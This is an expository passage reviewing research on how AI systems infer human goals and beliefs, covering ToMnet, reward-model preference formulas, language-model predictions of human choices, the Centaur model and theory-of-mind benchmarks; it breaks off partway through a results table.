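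According to Jha and colleagues, the main weakness of behaviour cloning is that it needs a lot of data and often fails in new settings, because the network has to learn what a person would do in every situation. It also copies people's mistakes. If the user wrongly thinks the board already has the summary, they will probably delete other passages they think are in the email. An assistant that predicted this correctly and deleted those passages for them would only make the same mistake sooner.

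### A network that learned to model other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of agents it had not encountered before. The agents were simple programs that moved around small grids. One part of the network turned records of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its character. A second part used the agent's actions so far in the current episode to produce a similar list describing its current state of mind. The third part used both lists to predict the agent's next moves. The researchers did not assign meanings to the numbers, and they trained all three parts together to improve the predictions.

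Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the trained network to a prior over agents, and the character description to a posterior for a particular agent. In the simplest test, each agent moved at random but had its own fixed tendencies, such as usually going left. The correct Bayesian answer is easy to calculate here, and ToMnet learned to approximate it. A ToMnet trained on one population made worse predictions about agents from another, so a learned prior can be wrong in the same way as one a designer chooses.

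In a later test, each grid contained four objects, and each agent had a fixed preference among them and planned the best route. After watching one path, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would go for in a new grid. The researchers then made the penalty for movement fifty times larger for a fifth of the agents, and these agents usually went to the nearest object. When an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from any starting point. When an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction that it would choose the same one next time was less certain. ToMnet learned from examples to make this kind of inference, which the food-truck model makes using explicit penalties.

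ToMnet also learned to predict some effects of false beliefs. Some agents could see only a small area around them, and objects occasionally swapped places out of their sight. ToMnet, which was given the whole grid, predicted that these agents would still head for an object's old location. It did this even when its training had included no swaps. But it didn't learn a sharp limit to what the agents could see, and predicted that distant swaps would slightly affect their next move when they had no effect.

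A network like this is fast because it does most of the computation during training, whereas inverse planning does it for each new action. But ToMnet had to be trained on many agents whose behaviour the researchers could generate at will. They also gave it a complete view of the grid, whereas an assistant can't see the covering email unless someone shares it.

### Ratings and the hidden decision model

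Developers of language models usually train them on human preferences as well as on text. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

This looks like a convenient way to turn a difference into a probability, but it is the Boltzmann rule for two options. With rewards as the values and β set to 1, that rule gives:

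P(A) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) turns this into 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), which is the formula above. If draft A has a reward of 2 and draft B a reward of 0, raters should choose A 88% of the time. The same calculation gave a user writing for the board an 88% chance of deleting the appendix instead of the summary. The rationality parameter is now part of the scale of the rewards, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every reward.

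The formula therefore assumes that if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The reward model also treats disagreement between people as noise in their choices. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a shorter report have a page limit and always prefer draft A, and the other 40% are writing for a board and always prefer draft B. If nothing in the request distinguishes them, the model learns a reward for A that is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for B. It would learn the same difference if everyone had the same goal but found the drafts almost equally good and chose A 60% of the time. An assistant that always produces the draft with the higher reward would then give 40% of its users the wrong one, and it couldn't determine from the rewards alone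 that asking a question would help.

### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model can read the request, the report and the deletion, then directly answer a question about the user's goal. Its knowledge of people comes mostly from what they have written, rather than from simulated agents. In ordinary use, it may produce a shorter report without mentioning a goal. A developer can get a probability for each goal in several ways.

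One method uses a language model's token probabilities to estimate how likely each goal is. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A developer can ask it to answer "1" if the user has a page limit or "2" if the text is for a non-technical board, then compare the probabilities of those two tokens. If they are 0.60 and 0.20, with the remainder spread over other tokens, dividing 0.60 by their sum of 0.80 gives the page limit a probability of 0.75. This covers only the goals on the list, and the order of the options can affect the result. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the token probabilities also depend on that reasoning, which may already contain a choice between the goals.

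Another way to gauge the model's confidence in an inferred goal is to ask it for a number. This works with open-ended goals and with models whose token probabilities are not available. However, the number is also generated text, and it matches how often the model is right only if training has made it do so.

The developer can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 answers are "page limit", the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, sampling a one-token answer repeatedly only gives a rough estimate of the token probabilities. Repeated sampling can add information when the model reasons before answering, but only if its reasoning varies between runs.

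### Predictions that make people too rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict which gamble a participant would choose in each of 9,831 questions, such as one offering a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. At least 15 people had answered each question, so the researchers knew what share had chosen each gamble.

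When the models reasoned first, repeated sampling turned out to be useless. The researchers checked a random 1,000 choices at a temperature of 0.7 and got the same answer every time, so they ran the remaining predictions only once. For direct answers, they sampled three of the models at least 15 times per question. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual shares, and the average squared difference between them:

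| Model | Correlation, direct | Correlation, with reasoning | Squared error, direct | Squared error, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.114 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.160 |

Reasoning made all three models better at identifying the more popular gamble, but it also made their errors larger. With reasoning, each prediction was all or nothing, while people often disagreed. Reasoning could likewise make an assistant more accurate about users' goals but make its probabilities less useful.

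The predictions also consistently overestimated how rational people are. With reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always chooses the gamble with the highest average payout, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. Asking the models to state what share of people would choose each gamble gave similar results, so the error didn't come only from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

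Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they asked the models to infer preferences from choices. Given two decisions in which someone had picked one set of sweets over others, the models judged which was better evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing one sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking the only one on offer. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

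The two results are compatible because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. In the sweets version, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with a model that assumes nearly rational choice. The language models had learned people's way of interpreting behaviour, including this mistake. Nobody in the study knew what the person choosing the sweets really liked, so the 0.97 measures agreement with human judges, not whether the inferences were true.

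Expecting a user to be too rational is like setting β too high. In the report example, raising β from 1 to 3 increased the probability of a page limit from 0.81 to above 0.99. An assistant that did this would treat a careless deletion as almost conclusive evidence of a page limit, and colleagues who checked its reasoning would probably agree with it.

### What training for helpfulness does

The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones still seem to have the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. It used transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured the token probability each model gave to what the person did next.

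Further training nearly always made the predictions worse, on average by 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small, but the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2, an older model family, to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models improved.

The researchers found that a model's single most likely answer was right less often after further training, which wouldn't happen if training only made the model more certain of the same answers. They suggest that training towards correct answers replaces what the base model had learned about human errors and habits. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models' own answers to economic questions about beliefs, where large advanced models often gave rational responses. On questions about preferences, though, their answers became more like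 people's.

These studies measure how well models predict choices in experiments, which is different from calibration about what a user wants. They still give reason for caution about a finished assistant's token probabilities, because the training that makes it helpful can also make it worse at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues also added personal details to the transcripts, such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but this barely improved predictions of individuals. Longer personal accounts may be more useful. *The AI interviewer* describes earlier work by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of over 1,000 people from interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers almost as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. An assistant may therefore learn more from what a user has told it than from their demographic profile.

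### Networks constrained by theories of choice

It is possible to train a network on human choices and keep some psychological structure. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this with the set of more than 10,000 gamble problems mentioned earlier. Ho and Griffiths explain the method. Under expected utility theory, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to:

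exp(Σ p × u(x))

Here x is each possible payout, p is its probability and u(x) is how much the person values it. The equation is another Boltzmann rule. Economists normally choose a formula for u in advance, but Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn it from the data. Prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities, replaces p with a function π(p) that the network can also learn. By removing one constraint at a time, the researchers could see which assumptions limited the predictions. The least constrained model was a network with no built-in theory, which predicted the choice from a description of both gambles.

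With enough data, the networks constrained by a theory predicted choices better than the best human-designed version of the same theory. Theories also help show what a network has learned. When Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions, the mixture of classic theories described earlier gave the clearest account. GPT-4-Turbo often predicted that people would choose rationally, but in other cases its predictions did not depend on the probabilities in the gambles at all.

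A learned model can also pick up psychological theory from its training data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trained networks first on artificial choices generated by psychological models, then on small sets of real human choices. The networks achieved the best results at the time on two standard tests. A developer with only a few records of how people edit reports could similarly train a model on simulated edits first, then on the real ones.

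### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices with a learned model. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained the model only to predict the participants' responses, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

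They then tested Centaur on people and tasks that it hadn't seen. Their measure was the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each person's actual choice. Like the Brier score, this gives the best expected result to a forecaster who states the true chance. The table converts the averages back into probabilities, as geometric means:

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychological model |
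|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

For new participants, Centaur did better than the specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the psychological models in the comparison were a narrow selection, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds.

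Other critics asked whether Centaur understands the experiments or relies on simpler patterns. For instance, people often repeat their last choice, so a model could predict many choices from earlier ones alone. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four. On two tasks, it beat them even when the researchers left only the earlier choices.

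Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the transcript still contained the choices of people who had never received it. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it must have used some of the information in it. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* adds that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success in new scenarios.

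A larger test supports part of their criticism. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. On their scale, 1 meant no loss of accuracy and 0 meant no better than chance. Without the instructions, the models scored 0.84. Replacing the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" lowered the score to −0.12. With only the earlier choices, it was −0.26. So models of this kind do use the content of an experiment, but mostly the events in it rather than the task description. An assistant that did the same might keep following a user's earlier edits after the user had asked for something different.

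Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur on familiar experiments. On new experiments, larger models were clearly better, and only three of their fourteen models beat the best language model that hadn't had the extra training. Centaur seems to transfer better. In their later study, Binz and colleagues found that the extra training improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, so further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people.

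Predicting one choice at a time is easier than producing realistic behaviour over many choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays more until they switch halfway through. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice is usually right, but when it plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the first option and never adapt. Centaur also adapted only weakly to the switch when it played on its own, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

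The evidence conflicts on another task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that its pattern of choices, unlike people's, didn't change with the number remaining. The two groups looked at different statistics, and a model can match people's total score without matching how they reached it. A model like Centaur may be good enough for a developer who wants to predict a user's next edit. Simulating how the user would work through a whole draft is harder, and the evidence that such a model can do it is much weaker.

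Even predicting the next edit perfectly wouldn't necessarily identify the user's goal. A user with a page limit and a user who wrongly thinks the board has the summary might both delete the summary and then the glossary. Centaur could predict both deletions without distinguishing between the two users, who need different help.

### Is there structure inside the network?

A network with no built-in variables for goals or beliefs may still develop something like them during training, as ToMnet sometimes did. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited its description of an agent's character to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together. In a more complicated test, ToMnet needed longer descriptions, and the researchers found it hard to see patterns in them. The type of agent and its preferred object separated clearly only after the researchers added a penalty that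 forced the network to compress its descriptions. ToMnet also distinguished two kinds of agent that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one anticlockwise.

A common method for language models is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. A researcher gives the model stories in which a character's belief is sometimes true and sometimes false, records the activity, and trains the probe to tell the two cases apart. If the probe works on new stories, the activity contains information about the belief, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. For example, Rabinowitz and colleagues' agents had an added output that reported where they believed objects were, and this output had no influence on what they did.

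A stronger test is to change the model's activity and see whether its answers change. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that a simple probe could recover characters' beliefs from a language model's activity, and that altering this activity changed how well the model did on theory-of-mind tasks. This suggests that the model uses some representation of belief, at least in short stories. It doesn't show that the model combines beliefs with goals as a structured model does, or that it would track a real user's beliefs through a long editing session.

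Researchers can also train probes for attributes of the user, such as expertise, but they need reliable labels. Beliefs are easy to label in a story, where the writer decides what each character believes, but a real user's beliefs are usually unknown. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to report beliefs, and they expected the method to fail outside simulations for this reason. Attributes that people can report about themselves are easier to check, but the results so far are modest. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and estimated their personalities. The estimates correlated with standard tests at no more than 0.443, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation between people.

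## How language models do on tests of theory of mind

Researchers can also test theory of mind by examining a language model's answers and actions. The oldest tests use questions about characters in short stories, and a model can pass them just by stating what a character believes. An assistant also has to use what it infers about a user's beliefs, for example to predict what the user will do next. Many models that state beliefs well have been much worse at using them, though at least one newer model does about equally well at both.

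### Story tests

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could pass false-belief tasks. The published 2024 version of the study used 40 tasks. A model solved a task only if it got eight variants of the story right, including some in which the character's belief was true. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares this result to the level of six-year-old children.

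Some of these tasks involve a container with a misleading label. In the usual version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so the character should expect chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to stories like this and gave them to GPT-3.5. One altered item goes roughly like this:

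> A clear plastic bag holds popcorn and no chocolate. Anyone who looks at the bag can see the popcorn, but the label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. What does she think is in the bag?

Sam should think it contains popcorn, because she can see it. GPT-3.5 answered that she would expect chocolate, as in the familiar version.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). But Ullman argues that researchers should start out sceptical and give a few telling failures more weight than a high average. Someone who understands why a label can mislead Sam should also understand why it can't do so when the popcorn is in plain view.

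The failure may have more to do with inferring what people can see than with reasoning about their beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the clear-container stories a little at a time to find the cause, and concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which stating such implications outright removed many of the errors.

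In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could usually work out what the speaker didn't know, but often didn't commit to an answer. The 2026 review warns that GPT-4's training data probably included many older tests, so it may have memorised their wording.

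False-belief stories also follow a pattern that is easy to learn, in which one character typically moves something while another is away. *ToMBench* (2024) tested a range of social abilities, and people averaged 86.1% while the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. But GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief stories.

Language models do worse on longer material. FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave, so each person misses part of what the others hear. Some of its questions ask who knows a piece of information or could answer a question about it. People average 87.5%. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4, averaged 40.5% when it reasoned step by step. It correctly identified who could answer a question only 26% of the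 time.

FANToM also has a stricter score, which gives credit for a conversation only if the model answers every type of question about it correctly. A model fails if, for example, it correctly says that one speaker missed a remark but then lists that speaker among the people who could repeat it. People score lower on this measure too.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024), checks separately whether a model can state what a character believes and whether it can use that belief to predict and judge what the character does. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The models they tested could usually tell that Mary didn't know about the mould. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps rather than report the mould, and worse still at judging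 whether paying was reasonable.

An assistant with this weakness could correctly state that the user thinks the board already has the summary, but still treat the deletion as a sign that the user doesn't care whether the board can follow the report.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) went further and required players to persuade someone to pick a particular option by choosing which facts to reveal in a chat. People did better than o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, when players first had to find out what the other party knew and wanted. When the game supplied this information, o1-preview did better than people. The model could use someone's preferences to plan but was poor at asking about them, which is a serious weakness in an assistant because users leave so much unsaid.

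In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could influence beliefs without conversation. They gave models a set of beliefs to bring about in simulated characters, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model could do this by moving people and objects. For instance, it could let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out and then move her.

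The researchers also built a story that reached each goal and asked the models questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows the share of 440 tasks involving false beliefs that each model passed:

| Model | Answering questions | Carrying out the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
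| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |

Three of these models understood the stories well but often failed to produce the same beliefs themselves. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but its failures overlapped surprisingly little. It failed 20% of the tasks overall, and only 27% of those whose questions it got wrong. So a developer couldn't learn much from the question-and-answer version about which tasks GPT-5 would fail.

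Forty people also did the tasks, using a click-and-drag display. GPT-5 was the only model that outperformed them. The people had passed two simple screening tasks but had no special training, and each attempted only 15 tasks.

Slater and colleagues report that GPT-5 was more sensitive than people to changes of setting, such as from a hospital to a hotel. Its success rate had a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points across the five settings, compared with 1 point for people. This is weak evidence, because with only 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points.

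The characters in these tasks did whatever the model directed, and the model didn't have to work out what they wanted. The results show that GPT-5 can often plan around what people see and believe, but the tasks didn't test whether it can infer a goal.

### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

Most of these tests compare a model's answers with a correct answer or with people's answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a language model has anything like a theory. They define a theory as a single set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour, which the model uses across different situations to both predict and explain actions. Such a theory could differ from the human one.

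The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024 and published the results in February 2026. The first test was for coherence. A character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either container but has beliefs about the contents, and he may like both fruits or only one. The researchers described all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents to GPT-4o and used its token probabilities to see which container it predicted Jason would open.

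They compared these predictions with simple models of rational choice. One model included beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and the others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's predictions matched the complete model best, so they looked coherent.

This wasn't a demanding test. Walking to the basket is worthwhile only if Jason thinks the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes, so even the complete model predicts the box 85% of the time. But GPT-4o also got some of the basket cases right, and its answers matched the complete model better than they matched a model that always predicted the box.

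The second test, for abstractness, told the same story in different terms. The character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two, and the character has beliefs about them but can't check. Waiting replaces walking, genres replace fruit, and every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other. The researchers asked GPT-4o to predict actions in both worlds, and also to infer beliefs and desires from actions. If it used the same principles in both, its answers in one world should closely predict its answers in the other:

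| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Actions | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| Desires | 0.18 |

Of these, inferring desires is the closest to inferring what a user wants, and it transferred worst between scenarios. GPT-4o's conclusions about whether Jason likes apples barely predicted its conclusions about whether a filmgoer likes action films, even though the evidence had the same structure.

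The two worlds are not perfectly equivalent, because waiting 85 minutes longer is probably a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. Someone who thought so could reasonably make somewhat different predictions for the two worlds. The researchers didn't test people on both, so we don't know how high a human correlation would be, but a difference in how burdensome the wait is doesn't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

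The third test checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each world. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's own action predictions, what it should infer from each action. Its actual inferences didn't match. A more lenient test gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action. Many different explanations could pass this test, but GPT-4o still often failed it.

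This matters for an assistant because each answer can look sensible by itself. Suppose a language model's predictions about deleting the summary match those of the earlier decision model with β = 1, which imply an 81% chance of a page limit. Suppose also that when the assistant asks the language model directly what the user wants, it gives the board a probability of 70%.

The assistant would then be relying on an explanation under which the deletion was unlikely, by the model's own estimates. If it used the inferred goal to choose which text to cut and the predictions to choose which suggestions to show, it would be acting on conflicting assumptions about the same user. It would also find it harder to correct its mistakes. An assistant can normally test a guess about a user's goal by checking whether the next edit fits it, but if the model's predictions don't follow from the goal it inferred,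 an unexpected edit may be only weak evidence about whether that goal was wrong.

Inverse planning avoids this inconsistency because it calculates its inferences from its predictions, though its conclusions can still be wrong.

Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to have the same problem, but they tested only GPT-4o. Newer models do much better on several related tasks, so the result may not apply to them.

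### Strategic games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that newer models can use predictions about others. Between August and October 2025, the researchers ran 2,099 language-model agents (repeated runs of a handful of models) and compared them with 251 people in two games.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices and took into account what the player probably expected it to do. Doing well over 150 rounds therefore required some anticipation of how the employer would react. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned less with an ordinary prompt, but improved when the researchers had them predict the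 employer's move before choosing:

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

With this prompt, GPT-4.1 also matched people. The last column makes the improvements harder to interpret. DeepSeek and Gemini earned more even though they predicted the employer's moves no better than a coin toss. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the new prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable to an opponent that adapted to them. A higher score in a game like this doesn't necessarily mean a model understands the other player better.

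The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, ranging from one that didn't reason about the player's thinking to one that accounted for the player's attempts to predict it. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. The conditions differed, however, because people had three seconds to choose and the models were given arbitrary letters instead of the names of the moves, to reduce bias from familiar words.

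These results don't really conflict with the findings about GPT-4o, because they concern different models and different abilities. Both players in a game are given the rules and the payoffs, which specify what each player wants, so GPT-5 only had to predict its opponent's moves. In the tests where GPT-4o did worst, it had to infer an unknown desire from an action. An assistant faces this second problem much more often, because the user's goal is usually unknown.

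### Tests closer to assistance

Several studies in 2026 moved from stories and games to situations more like an assistant's work. In *Beyond Words*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 390 cases in which a simulated user wants something reasonable but is mistaken about the situation. They based the cases on existing material about software, education, personal preferences and cultural differences.

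One user making a Chinese hot pot mistakes sesame paste for a soup base and tries to dissolve it in boiling water. When it won't dissolve, the user assumes it needs more heat or stirring. InternLM-3, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix, which helps the user continue with the wrong plan and leaves the false belief uncorrected. GPT-5's answer pointed out the mistake and explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce.

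The models had to explain the user's belief, describe the user and solve the problem. They did this once with only the initial request and observation, and again after seeing up to ten turns of the user's behaviour. Another language model scored the answers. The table averages the scores, out of 100, across the four areas:

| Model | Belief, request only | Belief, ten turns | Solution, request only | Solution, ten turns |
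|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 69 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58 | 66 | 48 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 63 |

Watching the user helped all three models find a solution much more than it helped them explain what the user believed. A model can apparently find the right fix without working out why the user went wrong. That may be enough for a single request, but a user who doesn't learn about their mistake is likely to repeat it.

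The researchers also gave three models the user's true belief and a description of the user, and the models' solutions improved. The solutions got worse when the researchers shuffled this information between cases. So knowing what the user believes helps, at least in these cases. But language models generated the users' beliefs and behaviour, and also scored the solutions. In a check against GPT-5.2, the scoring model gave the same score for only half of the solutions, though the two scores were usually within a point.

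In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave three models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, transcripts of six real conversations in which one person searched a building while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions by audio. After every remark, the models recorded what each speaker believed, wanted and was committed to. Two people did the same from the transcripts. The researchers compared all these records with ones that people had made while also watching video of the search.

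People recorded 233 beliefs that the video-based record didn't support, compared with 446 for Gemma, 645 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude Sonnet 4. But people contradicted the record at least as often as any of the models did, so they too made many mistakes when they couldn't see the building.

The error counts are hard to compare because each model judged its own records, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. In a check of one conversation, only 52% of the errors Claude identified in the people's records were real, compared with 88% of those o3-mini found in its own. False alarms probably inflated the human count, so the finding that models invent more beliefs may well be correct, but the counts can't be used to rank people and models reliably overall.

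Neither study could ask the people involved what they had been thinking. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, did this on a large scale. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, MIT and Google had 1,058 people use a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing, and asked them to note privately why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply. This produced 10,174 notes. The researchers then asked three leading models of early 2026 to infer these thoughts from the conversation, and another language model scored how similar the guesses were to the notes, from 1 to 5:

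| Model | Reason for the user's message | Reaction to the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |

On this scale, 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The models did worse on reactions, even though they could often see what the user wrote next.

In two conversations, a model misjudged how a user felt about a reply by going on what the user asked for next. In the first, a user asked for a three-day gym plan and also got long sections on nutrition and cardio. The user then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred that the user was satisfied with the plan, but the user was annoyed and had noted that they only wanted the three-day plan. In the other conversation, a user planning a quick meal before the gym said they had no microwave and asked for other suggestions. GPT-5.4 inferred that the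 user was partly dissatisfied, but the user had been delighted with the previous reply.

Users often don't say when they are dissatisfied. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages. An assistant that treats the absence of a complaint as approval would miss more than half of these cases. Experts in the Lumière study had a similar problem when they took users' cooperation as a sign that their own guesses were right.

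The private notes also helped the models predict what users would write next. Their predictions averaged 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message when they saw only the conversation, and 30.6 when they also saw the notes. So the notes contain useful information that the models couldn't recover from the conversation alone, although the predictions were still poor with the notes.

Low scores for inferring thoughts don't always mean a model would have given bad help. One user, who was struggling to manage their time, mentioned that people at home kept interrupting them. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that the user wanted advice about interruptions. It got the lowest possible score because the user's note said they had remembered another problem and wanted a more personal plan, but advice about interruptions would still have been useful.

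The study also didn't test people on the same conversations, and they might have found the guessing just as hard. Writing down their thoughts may have changed what users thought, and the notes could include only what users were aware of. Even so, the answers came from the users themselves, so they are better evidence about understanding real users than agreement with outside observers.

### Why models pass and fail

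One explanation for the mixed results is that models learn shortcuts from familiar stories. This fits GPT-3.5's mistake about the clear bag and GPT-4's unusually good scores on standard false-belief stories. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's success at bringing about beliefs, because that test required a series of actions rather than a familiar answer. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 could still have used shortcuts, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 reasons as people do.

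Models may also fail these tests because they lose track of events. To answer a question about what someone believes, a model must identify each event in the text, keep an accurate record of how the situation changes, and reason about what each person knows. Yi and colleagues built a system called PDDL-Mind to find out which of these steps causes the errors.

PDDL is a formal planning language like the one SIPS uses. The researchers wrote rules for seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. A language model translates the story into these actions, and an ordinary program then carries them out one at a time, ignoring any that are impossible. The program's record includes where everything is, which objects each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. The language model uses this record to answer the question.

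The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on FANToM and two other tests, one about a person's actions in a home (MMToM-QA) and one about the actions and conversations of several people (MuMA-ToM):

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
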